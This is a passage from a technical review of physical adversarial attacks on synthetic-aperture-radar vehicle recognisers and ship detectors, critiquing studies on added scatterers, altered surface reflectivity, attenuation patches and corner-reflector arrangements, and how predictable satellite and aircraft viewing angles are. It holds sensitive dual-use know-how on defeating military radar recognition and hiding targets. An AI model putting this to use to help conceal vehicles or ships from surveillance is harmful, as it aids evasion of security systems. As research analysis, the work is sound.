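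Raising the brightness limit so that one scatterer could be half a decibel (about 6% in amplitude) brighter than the vehicle's brightest pixel also raised the average fooling rate on the smaller test set, from 45.6% to 69.0%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to their software, which scales each image by its brightest pixel, so a brighter scatterer dims everything else. An attack that depends on this effect partly exploits the scaling rule, and other systems may scale their images differently.

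Peng and colleagues also compared SMGAA with digital attacks. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, cut the fooling rate of one scatterer from 53.7% to 40.1% and that of projected gradient descent, a digital attack, from 42.4% to 3.1%. This supports the idea that a few strong spots survive processing better than a faint pattern does. But to match the average change that one scatterer makes, Peng and colleagues limited projected gradient descent to changing each pixel by less than one step on a 255-step brightness scale, which put it at a disadvantage. Another digital attack, which concentrates its changes on the target, had a fooling rate of 69.2% after the same filter and beat the single scatterer throughout.

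A more serious problem is that SMGAA adds the scatterers' brightness to the vehicle's after discarding the phase of both. Peng and colleagues rely on the linearity of the imaging process, but that applies to complex images, which keep the phase, and their recognisers take brightness values. Suppose a pixel on the vehicle has a brightness of 0.6 and a scatterer contributes 0.4. SMGAA gives 1.0, but the real result could be anything from 0.2 to 1.0, depending on the phase difference between the two echoes. Moving the scatterer 8 mm towards the radar would be enough to change the result from one extreme to the other. It is unclear whether this raises or lowers the fooling rate, but the image that the attacker optimised may not be the one that the radar would form.

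### Keeping the scatterers out of the shadow

The vehicle's shadow is nearly black in the image, so a new echo there has little to interfere with. SMGAA often puts scatterers in shadows, and Peng and colleagues found that shadows were among the regions where a scatterer did the most damage. Ye and colleagues object that a reflector in the shadow would hardly show, and their objection applies to SMGAA because it draws the reflector at full strength. An object tall enough to stick out of the shadow would return an echo, but the two-dimensional scattering model doesn't include height.

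Ye and colleagues' On-Target Scatterer Attack therefore uses the same scattering model but rewards the search for keeping scatterers on the vehicle. With N scatterers, it maximises

L( F( x + I(Θ) ), y ) + (λ/N) × the sum of S(xᵢ, yᵢ) over the N scatterers,

where S is a placement score and λ sets how much that score counts. To calculate S, they put a narrow bell-shaped bump on every pixel of the vehicle, add up the bumps and cap the total. The score is then the same everywhere on the vehicle and falls away steeply outside it. A scatterer on the vehicle can move freely to raise the loss, but once it crosses the edge, the slope of the score pulls it back.

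They tested the attack on nine recognisers with 100 images, ten per class. Their charts show it beating SMGAA with one, two or three scatterers, and they describe the improvement as significant. However, before scoring SMGAA, they removed any of its scatterers that lay off the vehicle. SMGAA had chosen its scatterers to work as a group, so removing some was bound to weaken the attack. The test therefore shows only that an attack designed to keep its scatterers on the vehicle beats one designed without that limit. Measuring how much the limit weakens an attack would require a comparison with SMGAA's full set of scatterers.

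Together, the two objections leave SMGAA's figures weakly supported over much of the image. Scatterers in the shadow wouldn't receive the radar's pulses, and the interference that SMGAA neglects is strongest for scatterers on the vehicle. The On-Target Scatterer Attack places all its scatterers on the vehicle and adds them in the same way.

Both attacks assume a fixed, known viewing angle. Ye and colleagues present the placement limit as a step towards attacks that work from any direction, but this is only partly right, because a reflector on the left side of a truck is in shadow when the radar passes on the right. They also plan to replace the two-dimensional model with a three-dimensional one.

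### Changing the vehicle's surface

Two studies from Central South University start from a three-dimensional model of the vehicle instead. Both use RaySAR, an open-source simulator that traces radar rays as they bounce off the vehicle and the ground. Each patch of the model's surface has a reflection coefficient for mirror-like echoes and a scattering coefficient for diffuse ones. RaySAR uses the model's geometry to account for blocking and multiple bounces, both of which the two-dimensional scatterer attacks leave out. It still approximates the strength of each echo with formulas borrowed from optics.

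Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, change both coefficients. Their formula blends each patch's original coefficient with that of the surrounding ground:

new coefficient = (1 − w) × vehicle's coefficient + w × ground's coefficient.

A larger weight w makes that patch reflect more like the ground. The attacker can't calculate a gradient through RaySAR, so the method estimates one. It changes a batch of weights slightly, simulates the images again, runs the recogniser and divides the change in loss by the size of the step. This requires the recogniser's output scores but no knowledge of its internal workings.

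Cui and colleagues trained their recognisers entirely on simulated images of six MSTAR vehicle types, on which accuracy before the attack was 100%, and then attacked each type from 36 directions. For one network, ResNet-50, the results varied so much between vehicles that the average fooling rate, about 64%, is a poor guide to any of the six. Accuracy fell to zero for the BRDM-2 scout car and to 2.8%, or one image in 36, for the 2S1 howitzer. It stayed at 80.6% for the ZSU-23-4 air-defence vehicle and at 100% for the BTR-60 carrier. Cui and colleagues suggest that the BTR-60's outline and texture are too distinctive for the network to confuse it with anything else.

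Random changes to the surface left accuracy at 88.9% or higher for every type, so the choice of coefficients matters. The paper doesn't test a uniform coating that makes the whole vehicle reflect more like the ground. Without that comparison, it is difficult to tell how much of the effect comes from an adversarial attack on the neural network and how much from ordinary camouflage, which would make a vehicle harder to recognise by any method.

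An attacker needs to know less about the viewing geometry for this attack than for the scatterer attacks. It fixes the radar's elevation at 15° but optimises one set of coefficients over azimuths all the way around the vehicle. It is therefore an exception to Lemeire and colleagues' statement that earlier physical attacks assume known viewing angles. Its success still varied with azimuth, and on the T-72 tank the average fooling rate over ten networks was 84.2% from 0° to 59° and 48.0% from 120° to 179°.

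*SAR-PATT* (2024) starts with changes to the image and works back to the vehicle's surface. RaySAR records each ray that returns to the radar as a point with a brightness. The method first changes these brightnesses digitally, using a loss that rewards a wrong label and penalises large changes, and discards the smallest changes. It then finds the triangle of the vehicle model that each altered point came from and searches for the scattering coefficient that would reproduce the new brightness. Finally, it simulates the vehicle again with the new surface.

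The fooling rate after that last step shows how well the digital pattern survives on an object. Averaged over six networks, it fell from 99.0% to 97.9% for a simulated car and from 77.1% to 67.0% for a jeep. The paper links this difference to the car's model having many small triangles and the jeep's having the fewest, so the jeep's surface can reproduce only a coarser version of the pattern.

These rates are hard to interpret because the data set mixes real and simulated images. The ten original classes are real MSTAR images, but the only vehicles attacked, the car, jeep and van, are simulated. A network might learn to recognise those three partly from the look of a simulated image, and the results don't show how that affects the attack. *SAR-PATT* doesn't compare its attack with any other method, and describes its experiments as a test of feasibility, not strength.

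The paper also reports that the fooling rate changed little across five viewing angles from 19° to 27°, with the vehicle turned through a full circle at each. It concludes that the attack isn't limited to one perspective. But the algorithm takes the simulated radar's position as an input and calculates a surface for that position, and the paper leaves designing a single surface that works from many views to future work. The result seems to mean that an attacker can find a suitable surface for any known angle, though repainting a car for each pass of the radar would be difficult.

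### Changing the signal

Attackers could also interfere with the radar's signal. Ruan and colleagues count this as a true physical attack if the attacker finely controls the interference's strength and phase. A related idea uses metasurfaces, panels whose reflection an operator can switch electronically while the pulses arrive. *SAR-PATT* describes one such proposal, SAR-PeGA, which shifts the phase of the reflected signal in a chosen sequence to create a pattern in the image. Lemeire and colleagues note that metasurface technology is still developing.

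The newest proposal concerns detection, and so bears on an attacker who wants the radar to miss a target altogether. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, try to hide ships from YOLOv5, a widely used detector. Earlier patch attacks paste a new pattern over part of the image, which looks out of place in a SAR image. The Adversarial Attenuation Patch subtracts a pattern from the ship instead:

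altered image = x − δ inside the patch, and x elsewhere.

The method computes the pattern δ using gradient steps, as other digital attacks do. It sets the pattern's average strength based on the average brightness of the area it covers and trims extreme values, so that the ship dims without leaving an obvious hole in the image.

The standard score here is mAP50, which reflects both missed ships and false alarms. It counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. On 100 test images, the score fell from 97.9 to 37.2, although the paper's text gives the starting score as 96.7. The share of ships that the detector missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false alarms rose from 0.04 to 1.02 per image. The added false alarms could work against an attacker who is trying to hide ships, since they could prompt someone to look.

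The best of the earlier patch attacks left the score at 64.0, but the comparison favors the new patches. Zhang and colleagues sized and placed their own patches using the true labels, which give each ship's position, but placed the earlier ones at random. They also don't report what happens when each ship is dimmed by the same average amount. A detector that looks for bright shapes on dark water would probably miss some of those ships too.

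Zhang and colleagues did no jamming, even in simulation. They give an equation that adds a transmitter's signal to the ship's echo before the radar forms the image, and they envisage that the sum would match their altered image. To dim an echo, the added signal must arrive nearly opposite to it in phase. If the two are equally strong and the added signal is more than 60° from exactly opposite, the pixel gets brighter. At a wavelength of 3 cm, 60° corresponds to half a centimetre of path. The attacker would therefore need to know where the ship will appear and the phase of its echo, which changes with the viewing angle.

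The method also uses expectation over transformation, with random rotations, crops and brightness changes. But rotating a finished SAR image doesn't show the ship from another direction.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Geometry assumed known | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SRAW-Attack* | Positions of pixels | The exact image | 78.6% fooled |
| Su and colleagues, 2025 | Values of pixels | The exact image | Accuracy down to 28.8% |
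| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Adds up to three scatterers | The exact image, and so both angles | 87.2% fooled with three |
| Ye and colleagues, 2023 | Adds up to three scatterers, on the vehicle only | The exact image and the vehicle's outline in it | Beats SMGAA under the placement limit |
| Cui and colleagues, 2024 | Reflection from the vehicle's surface | Elevation, but not azimuth | 0% to 100% fooled, depending on the vehicle |
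| *SAR-PATT* | Scattering from the vehicle's surface | The simulated radar's position | 67.0% to 97.9% fooled, depending on the vehicle |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Dims the ship in the image | The exact image and the ship's position | mAP50 down from 97.9 to 37.2 |

The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. *SAR-PATT* has the highest fooling rate, 97.9%, but on a simulated car, while the 87.2% rate comes from real images of ten military vehicles. The classes, networks and allowed changes also differ, and detection scores measure something different from fooling rates.

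Fooling rates can differ widely even for the same attack on the same data set. Peng and colleagues and *SRAW-Attack* both ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on MSTAR images with full access to eight networks, but the average fooling rate was 99.8% in the first study and 69.6% in the second. Projected gradient descent had a higher rate in the second study, 73.0% compared with 42.4% under one of Peng and colleagues' very tight limits. If the choice of networks and settings can shift the result by 30 percentage points, a gap of that size between two different attacks in two different simulators is weak evidence of which is stronger.

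Simulators also add uncertainty. Peng and colleagues (2024) compared digital attacks built from real SAR images with attacks built from simulated images of the same targets, testing both on recognisers trained on real images. The best average success rate against eleven recognisers was about 80% for attacks built from real images and 40% for those built from simulated ones. The attackers in that study didn't have the recogniser, so the figures don't carry over directly to the attacks in the table, but they show that the difference between simulated and real images can halve an attack's success rate.

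An attack can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. Cui and colleagues and *SAR-PATT* use RaySAR both to design their attacks and to score them, and the two scatterer attacks use the scattering centre model for both steps. If the simulator makes some echo too bright, the search may rely on that echo, and the error will then count as a success. Designing an attack in one simulator and scoring it in another would expose some of these cases, but none of the four papers does so.

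## What happens when the attacker does not know the viewing angle?

An attacker who edits a finished SAR image doesn't have to guess the viewing angle, because the image already shows the vehicle from that angle. But reflectors have to be in position before the radar arrives, and their effect depends on the angle from which it views them. Of the physical attacks described so far, only the surface attack by Cui and colleagues tried to work from every azimuth with a single design.

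### Why one pattern does not fit every view

One axis of a SAR image points away from the radar and the other runs along the flight path. When the radar comes from a new direction, both axes turn with it, so a reflector that stays put on the ground shows up in a different pixel. If the reflector is a distance r from the centre of the image and the azimuth changes by an angle Δ, its spot moves by

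2r · sin(Δ/2).

For a reflector 3 m from the vehicle's centre, a 10° change in viewing angle moves the spot 0.52 m, or about 1.7 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel. A 45° change moves it 2.3 m, or about 7.7 pixels, and a 180° change moves it 20 pixels, to the far side of the vehicle. These are distances on the ground, and an image that plots straight-line distance from the radar shrinks the range axis by 3% at an incidence of 75° and by 29% at 45°.

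Suppose an attacker finds that a bright spot at one pixel, 3 m from the centre, fools the recogniser, and uses a reflector to create it. If the radar then views the vehicle from 45° further round, the spot will appear nearly eight pixels away, where it may have no effect. To keep it at the original pixel, someone would have to move the reflector 2.3 m around the vehicle.

A change in incidence also moves the spot if the reflector is above the ground. An object 2 m up appears about 0.5 m too close to the radar at 75° incidence and 2 m too close at 45°, a difference of nearly five pixels.

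The spot's brightness also changes with the viewing angle. For a corner reflector with square plates, the three-bounce echo falls to about half its peak amplitude when the radar is 20° to one side of the central direction, and it fades further towards the edge of the 90° horizontal sector that the reflector covers.

The vehicle's own image also changes with the viewing angle. Two small scatterers on the hull, 25 cm apart and equally far from the radar, can fall in the same pixel, where their echoes reinforce each other. If the radar moves 1.8° around the vehicle, one scatterer becomes about 8 mm closer than the other. The round trip doubles that difference to about half of MSTAR's 3 cm wavelength, so the echoes cancel. Fine detail can therefore change completely within a couple of degrees, and a digital attack that depends on exact pixel values is unlikely to keep working. Coarser features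 change more slowly. Lemeire and colleagues describe the effect of a small change in azimuth as smooth and much like rotating the picture, which is why one arrangement of reflectors might work over a range of angles.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, faced the same problem with cameras. Earlier experiments had shown that ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a small change of viewpoint, and some researchers took this as a sign that real systems were safe. Athalye and colleagues' answer was expectation over transformation, which builds the changes of viewpoint into the search. The attacker chooses a set of conditions T, such as camera positions and lighting, and looks for the altered object x′ that maximises the average, over conditions t drawn at random from T, of

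log P( y′ | t(x′) ) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ).

Here x is the original object, t(x′) is the picture the camera would take of the altered object, and P is the probability the recogniser gives to y′, the wrong label the attacker wants. The distance d measures how different the two objects look, and λ sets the weight given to that difference.

Each step of the search estimates the average from a sample of conditions, because there are infinitely many. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues rendered 40 random views at a time. For a fixed view, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface pattern, plus a constant. The search can therefore calculate how each surface point affects the recogniser's score in each of the 40 pictures, and change the pattern in the direction that helps the attack most on average. It then draws some new views and repeats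 the process.

They used this method to print two plastic objects in colour, a turtle meant to be recognised as a rifle and a baseball meant to be recognised as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each from different angles. The recogniser labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16%, and labelled it correctly in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59%, gave it another wrong label in 31%, and labelled it correctly in 10%. Most radar papers count any wrong label as a success, and by that standard the fooling rates would be 98% and 90%. The recogniser labelled an unaltered turtle and baseball correctly every time. No SAR attack has a comparable result with real objects and a real sensor.

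The method has limits that matter for radar. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of conditions usually requires a larger change to the object, and that success isn't guaranteed outside the chosen range. If the range is too wide, no suitable change may exist. They also tried universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a recogniser when added to many different images. Preliminary tests showed that these don't necessarily keep working when the viewpoint changes.

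A high average can also hide directions from which the attack fails, partly because the search raises the average loss rather than the number of views that fool the recogniser. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the recogniser gives to the true class. For example, an attacker might consider only two directions, east and west. Arrangement A leaves p at 0.01% from the east and 90% from the west, so the losses are 9.2 and 0.1 and the average is 4.7. Arrangement B leaves p at 30% from both directions, with a wrong class at 60%, so the average loss is 1.2. B fools the recogniser from both directions and A only from the east, but the search selects A because its average loss is higher. An attacker could avoid this by capping each view's loss.

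Different viewing angles can also require conflicting changes to the design. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies painted patterns that hide cars from camera-based detectors. If a patch of paint needs to be lighter for the front view and darker for the side view, the two changes cancel and the patch stays as it was. The paper's method ranks the views, starting with those where the camouflage works worst, and removes from each view's change any part that overlaps with the changes already handled. When two changes are exact opposites, the method keeps the one for the view where the camouflage works worse. Together with a separate correction for distance, this raised the success rate across angles by an average of 11.03% over the best earlier method.

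In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), every camouflage compared still worked relatively well from the front and rear of a car and worse from the side, although the paper's own design lost the least effectiveness there. The paper attributes this to searches that tend to take a shortcut by concentrating the useful pattern in compact areas, such as the front and rear.

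Radar researchers also have difficulty producing the views. A graphics program can draw a painted car convincingly from any angle, but Lemeire and colleagues considered no available radar simulator good enough for the mix of materials in a real scene, so they had to use recorded images. They chose MSTAR because other SAR data sets lack repeated images of one scene from many angles. They could therefore average only over views that an aircraft had recorded in the 1990s.

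### SAIPAS: reflectors facing all round the compass

SAIPAS, a method developed by Lemeire and colleagues, applies this kind of averaging to corner reflectors. They assume an attacker who wants to cause any wrong label and who knows everything about the recogniser and the radar's specifications, but not the radar's viewing angle. The attacker can put reflectors on the vehicle or on the ground around it, and has time to work out their positions and orientations.

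The specifications include how the radar collects and processes its data. Lemeire and colleagues assume that the radar works in spotlight mode, keeping its beam on one patch of ground as it flies past, and that it transmits and receives horizontally polarised waves. They also assume that it turns the echoes into an image with the range-Doppler algorithm, a standard method. MSTAR's radar matches these assumptions. The framework could handle other radars, but someone would have to rewrite the simulation for each.

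Since a corner reflector covers about 90° of azimuth, at least four are necessary to cover the full circle. SAIPAS spaces the directions they face evenly around the compass. With m reflectors, reflector i faces

φᵢ = φ₁ + (i − 1) · 360°/m.

The search chooses φ₁, which turns the whole set, and then three numbers for each reflector: two for its position and one for its tilt. Four reflectors therefore give 13 numbers to choose. Writing Θ for all of them and P(Θ) for the resulting reflectors, the attacker maximises

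(1/N) × the sum, over n = 1 to N, of L( F( O(S, vₙ, s) + O(P(Θ), vₙ, s) ), y ).

Bob used this sum for his truck, with v₁ to v_N as the directions for which he has images. The stated aim of SAIPAS is to cause a wrong label from every direction above the ground. That condition is either met or not, which gives a search little guidance, so SAIPAS uses the average loss instead.

Spacing the reflectors evenly simplifies the search for an arrangement that works from all sides. With four reflectors, only one faces the radar at any time, so each one's position and tilt affect only the views in its own 90° sector. Once φ₁ is fixed, the attacker can search for each reflector separately. A camouflage designer can't divide the task this neatly, because a car's roof and corners are visible from several sides.

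Lemeire and colleagues simulate a reflector's echo by following the wave along fifteen paths: three with one bounce off a plate, six with two bounces and six with three. They treat the plates as perfect mirrors to find where each path goes and how much of the last plate it lights up. Then they calculate the electric current that the wave sets up on that lit area, and add up the waves that the current sends back towards the radar. This part of the simulation is based on a 1995 model whose predictions agreed closely with measurements of real reflectors.

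The echo is a weaker, delayed copy of the transmitted pulse:

A · cos( 2πf₀(t − τ) + πK(t − τ)² ), with τ = 2r/c.

The amplitude A comes from the fifteen paths, f₀ is the centre frequency, K is the frequency sweep rate, r is the distance from the reflector to the radar, and τ is the pulse's round-trip time. The simulation calculates this echo for each pulse along the flight path, forms an image from the echoes as the radar would, and adds it to the recorded image.

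The method then keeps a population of arrangements, mixes and alters them to make new ones, and retains those that raise the average loss. The search needs only the recogniser's output scores, not its gradients, so an attacker could run it on a copy of the recogniser without knowing its internal workings. It also needs many simulated images. Scoring one arrangement on views every 10° at two incidence angles takes 72, though the attacker can calculate a reflector's echo strength for every direction in advance and look it up.

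### How well the averaged attack works

With four reflectors, SAIPAS fooled the recogniser 69.1% of the time. When Lemeire and colleagues placed four reflectors at random, with the same coverage of compass directions, the rate was 7.4%. Bright spots alone therefore have very little effect on this recogniser, and nearly all of the effect comes from choosing the arrangement. The random baseline makes the result more convincing, and it shows roughly how well four reflectors would work for an attacker who can't calculate where to put them.

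The 69.1% rate is an average over MSTAR's ten vehicles. Each vehicle was parked in one place and had its own arrangement, so the rate covers ten physical scenes, no matter how many images the test used. It is unknown whether an arrangement would still work if the same vehicle were parked in another field.

With three reflectors, the fooling rate fell to 40.7%. Three reflectors cover only 270° of azimuth, and from the other 90° the radar gets almost no echo from any of them. That gap alone should have lowered the rate to about three quarters of 69.1%, or 52%. The further drop is hard to explain, because each reflector does the same job as before. The search, which relies on chance, may have found worse positions in some runs. In that case, differences of about ten points between these experiments may not mean much.

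With eight reflectors, two face the radar from any direction, and the rate rose to 82.2%. If each of the two had an independent 69.1% chance of success, the rate would be about 90%. It is lower probably because a second well-placed reflector tends to fail at the same views as the first. Doubling the number of reflectors added 13 percentage points, but eight are also easier for a person to notice than four.

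The attack's success depends heavily on how many views the attacker has. The rate fell to 37.0% when the images used for the search were 90° apart instead of about 10°, which left about one azimuth for each of the four reflectors. That is still five times the random rate, so even sparse images help.

An earlier version of the paper, which called the method SAAIPAA, reported different figures: 65.8% with four reflectors, 10.3% with random placement, 88.3% with eight reflectors, and 52.5% with images 90° apart. The results rank in the same order in both versions, but the figure for images 90° apart is more than 15 points lower in the later version. The attack's success evidently depends on details of the experiment as well as on what the attacker knows.

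The viewing angle is also less uncertain in these tests than in the formula, which covers every incidence from directly overhead to the horizon. MSTAR covers so few incidence angles that the attacker in effect knows the incidence to within two degrees for seven of the ten vehicles. The experiments are good evidence about an unknown azimuth but weak evidence about an unknown incidence, and they provide no evidence about a radar that looks down more steeply than 45°.

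### What is it worth to know the angle?

Lemeire and colleagues also tested attackers who can estimate the viewing angle, for instance from a partly known flight path. The estimate may be wrong by up to a set limit in both azimuth and incidence. For limits up to ±45°, one reflector is enough because its 90° of coverage includes every possible azimuth. The researchers pointed the reflector in the estimated direction and searched only for its position, using the one image taken from that direction. They then tested it on every image of the vehicle within the limit.

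At ±45°, the reflector fooled the recogniser 47.3% of the time. The rate rose as the uncertainty shrank, and reached as much as 99.2% when the attacker knew the angle exactly. (The earlier version of the paper gave the 47.3% for an uncertainty of ±90°, which can't be right for a reflector that covers 90° in all.)

| Knowledge of the viewing angle | Reflectors | Reflectors facing the radar | Images used in the search | Fooling rate |
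|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, at random | 1 | None | 7.4% |
| None | 3 | 0 or 1 | About every 10° | 40.7% |
| None | 4 | 1 | About every 10° | 69.1% |
| None | 8 | 2 | About every 10° | 82.2% |
| None | 4 | 1 | Every 90° | 37.0% |
| Within ±45° | 1 | 1 | One | 47.3% |
| Exact | 1 | 1 | One, which is also the test image | Up to 99.2% |

The 30-point gap between 99.2% and 69.1% doesn't measure the value of knowing the angle. An attacker who knows the angle to within ±45° does worse than one who knows nothing about it, 47.3% against 69.1%. Extra knowledge can't explain that drop, because the better-informed attacker could ignore it and set out the same four reflectors.

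The gap comes from the images, not the number of reflectors, since only one reflector faces the radar in both cases. For each quarter of the compass, the attacker with four reflectors had images from about nine azimuths and could also adjust the tilt, while the attacker with one reflector had a single image and a fixed direction. The 47.3% is most fairly compared with the 37.0% from images 90° apart, where the attacker also had about one azimuth per reflector. The remaining ten points may come from the choice of image, because the attacker with an estimate used one from the middle of the possible range and the other experiment didn't ensure this.

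An attacker with an uncertain estimate would do better to average over all the directions it allows, weighting the more likely ones more heavily. In the formula, that means replacing 1/N with a separate weight for each view. With images every 10° and an estimate good to ±45°, a single reflector would have roughly the same task as each of the four in the main experiment, and should reach a fooling rate of about 69%. If so, knowing which quarter of the compass the radar will come from would let the attacker use one reflector instead of four, but raising the fooling rate much would take a narrower estimate.

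Knowing the exact viewing angle would raise the success rate by an uncertain amount, probably less than 30 points. The 99.2%, unlike the 69.1%, was measured on the same images that the search used. It shows that almost every image has some spot where a reflector changes the label, but not that an attacker could find that spot before the radar takes the image.

The 99.2% is also surprising given the results of SMGAA, Peng and colleagues' 2022 attack. Under the same favourable conditions, a single point-like scatterer fooled the networks only about 22% of the time, although SMGAA allowed brighter scatterers than SAIPAS does. Differences in the networks and search methods may account for some of the gap. The starting positions may also matter. SMGAA begins its search on the vehicle and its shadow, while SAIPAS can also put a reflector on the open ground nearby, and recognisers trained on MSTAR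 are known to rely on that ground. If so, the high rate may be due as much to MSTAR as to corner reflectors. Lemeire and colleagues decline to compare their rates with those of other physical attacks because each uses different rules for what an object can do to the image, and loose rules can make a high rate trivial to achieve.

MSTAR would allow a fairer test. It has nearly complete circles of images of each vehicle at incidence angles of 73° and 75°. A researcher could find the reflector's position using an image from one circle, then test it on the image with the closest azimuth from the other. The two images come from separate passes over the same scene, so the attacker would know the angle almost exactly without having the test image. The researcher could then repeat the test over wider and wider ranges of azimuth, keeping one reflector facing the radar throughout and letting the search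 use all the images in each range. This would show how the attack's success depends on how precisely the attacker knows the viewing angle.

SAIPAS removes the need to know where the radar will be, but it requires the attacker to know much more about the target, which the fooling rates don't reflect. The attacker needs images from all around the vehicle, about 36 for each incidence angle at the spacing in the main experiments, instead of the one good image that is enough when the viewing angle is known. The attacker could collect these images by flying a similar radar in circles around the parked vehicle, or could simulate them, though Peng and colleagues' 2024 experiments suggest that simulation could greatly reduce the success rate.

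### What the simulation leaves out

The most serious omission is shadowing. SAIPAS calculates each reflector's echo as if nothing stood between it and the radar, and Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the range of directions from which the reflectors are visible. Nothing in the search favors placing an east-facing reflector on the east side of the vehicle. If the reflector ends up on the west side, the vehicle blocks the radar's view of it from the east, but the simulation still draws the bright spot.

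Such blocking would be common, because most of the MSTAR images were taken at incidence angles of 73° or 75°, where vehicles cast long shadows. Lemeire and colleagues criticise SMGAA for putting scatterers in shadows, but the same criticism applies to their own attack. A fairly simple remedy would be for the search to use a rough model of the vehicle's shape and reject any position that the vehicle hides from the side the reflector faces. It is unknown how far the 69.1% would fall under that rule.

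The simulation also leaves out waves that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector. A metal plate next to a metal hull can form a new corner with it, and the echo may be strong and appear in a different pixel from the reflector's own. This matters most for reflectors on the vehicle or right beside it. An earlier attack by Ma and colleagues, which also used corner reflectors near the target, calculated the echo from a physical model of the target and the reflectors. Such a calculation could include these bounces, but it replaces the recorded image of the vehicle with a simulated one, and Lemeire and colleagues note that the attack covered only one viewing angle.

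SAIPAS also ignores height, giving each reflector only two coordinates, as though all of them stood on flat ground. If a reflector were on a roof 2 m up, its spot in the image would be off by nearly two pixels at an incidence of 75° and almost seven at 45°. The shift is always towards the radar, so its direction relative to the vehicle changes with azimuth, and the attacker can't correct for it by moving the reflector once. Adding a third coordinate would fix this, at least in simulation.

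Other errors would arise in the field. Lemeire and colleagues list aircraft that stray from the planned path, rough reflector surfaces, and clutter that the model leaves out. They also assume that the attacker can place and point each reflector precisely. An arrangement that works from many directions already has to tolerate changes in the position and brightness of its spots, so it might cope with a few centimetres of misplacement better than one designed for a single view. An attacker could also include random errors of position and tilt in the average, as Athalye and colleagues did with random colour errors so that their turtle would withstand inaccurate printing.

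Nobody has tried SAIPAS outdoors. Measurements support both the reflector model and the MSTAR images of the vehicles, but the experiments depend on the sum of the two, which no radar has recorded. As a useful first trial, a team could image a parked vehicle from several sides, with and without the reflectors, and check whether the difference between the two images matches the simulated spots. This wouldn't need a recogniser.

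## How predictable is the viewing angle in practice?

An attacker who can't control a radar's viewing angle may still be able to predict it, and how well depends mostly on what carries the radar. Zhang and colleagues at RAND reject hiding a vehicle behind a hill, in the hill's radar shadow, as impractical because the hiding side can't control where the sensor looks from. They make the same point about cameras on aircraft. This is a good objection to any trick that works from only one direction.

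Research on SAR recognisers is vague about how predictable the viewing angle is. Lemeire and colleagues begin their paper by noting the growing number of radar satellites, but the radar they simulate moves at 50 m/s and is 4.5 or 5 km from the target, like a slow aircraft nearby. A satellite moves about 150 times as fast, hundreds of kilometres away, on a path its operator can hardly change.

### Why satellites are the easiest to predict

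The US military tracks satellites and publishes the orbits of most of them, and amateur observers follow many of the rest. From this information, anyone can calculate a satellite's path over the next few days to within a few kilometres. Errors of that size barely affect the viewing angle. If a satellite 550 km up views a truck at an incidence of 35°, a forecast that puts its path 10 km too far to one side gets the incidence wrong by less than a degree. For an aircraft 5 km from the truck at an incidence of 75°, flying 1 km closer at the same height would change the incidence by almost 4°.

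The orbit also determines the satellite's heading. Most radar satellites have near-polar orbits, so they cross any given region going roughly north on some passes and roughly south on others. The radar points to one side of the path, roughly at right angles to it. If it looked at both sides, points equally far to the left and right would land in the same pixel, because the radar sorts echoes by distance. These satellites therefore view their targets from roughly the east or the west.

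Satellite radars also work mostly within a limited span of incidences, between about 20° and 55°. If the radar looks down too steeply, it separates points on the ground poorly. At 20°, a range resolution of 25 cm becomes 73 cm along the ground. If it looks too far to the side, the echoes are weak. From 550 km up, a truck at an incidence of 75° is about 1,500 km away, compared with 660 km at 35°, and its echo is nearly 30 times weaker.

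Of the 7,434 MSTAR images that Lemeire and colleagues list, only the 1,148 taken at 45° fall in that range. Satellites best fit the assumption of a known viewing angle, but most of the evidence from the attack experiments comes from angles at which satellites rarely work.

### Four directions from one satellite

One example is a truck parked facing due north at a latitude of 50°. At that latitude, a typical near-polar satellite heads about 15° west of north (a compass heading of 345°) on northbound passes and 15° west of south (195°) on southbound ones. If the radar looks to the right on a northbound pass, it points towards 75°, so from the truck the radar is in the opposite direction, at 255°. The same calculation works for southbound passes and left-looking radars.

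| Satellite's heading | Side the radar looks to | Direction from the truck to the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound, 345° | Right | 255° |
| Northbound, 345° | Left | 75° |
| Southbound, 195° | Right | 105° |
| Southbound, 195° | Left | 285° |

A radar that can look only to the right views the truck from two directions, and one that can look either way views it from four. Each direction is a small range, because the bearing shifts by a few degrees depending on how far the truck is from the satellite's path. If each range is 10° wide, the four together cover 40° of the compass, or a ninth of it, whereas a drone could approach from any direction.

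On any single pass, the truck is on only one side of the satellite's path, so the attacker knows which way the radar would have to look to image it. A radar that can look to either side gives the operator more passes to choose from. The attacker can't tell from the orbit which of those passes the operator will choose, or whether the radar will image the truck at all.

These are compass directions, which match the azimuths only because the truck faces due north. If it faced 40° instead, the four azimuths would be 215°, 35°, 65° and 245°. An attacker therefore needs to know the truck's heading as well as the satellite's.

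### Aircraft, drones and missiles

Planners usually choose a crewed aircraft's route before take-off. The other side can't look it up, but may still be able to infer it from geography. In one scenario that Zhang and colleagues describe for a camera, the aircraft flies at 25,000 feet and stays 250 km from its target. A radar on that aircraft would view the target at an incidence of about 89°, almost along the ground. If the aircraft flew a 100 km leg parallel to a border and kept its beam on the target, the azimuth would change by only 23°. The azimuth can therefore be nearly as predictable as a satellite's if the aircraft has to stay behind a border, but it is much less predictable if the aircraft can fly over the target area.

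A drone's operator can change the approach during the flight. The drone can also circle the truck with its radar pointing inwards, which gives the recogniser a view from every azimuth within minutes. Even an attacker who learned the planned route would have trouble preparing for these changes in viewing angle.

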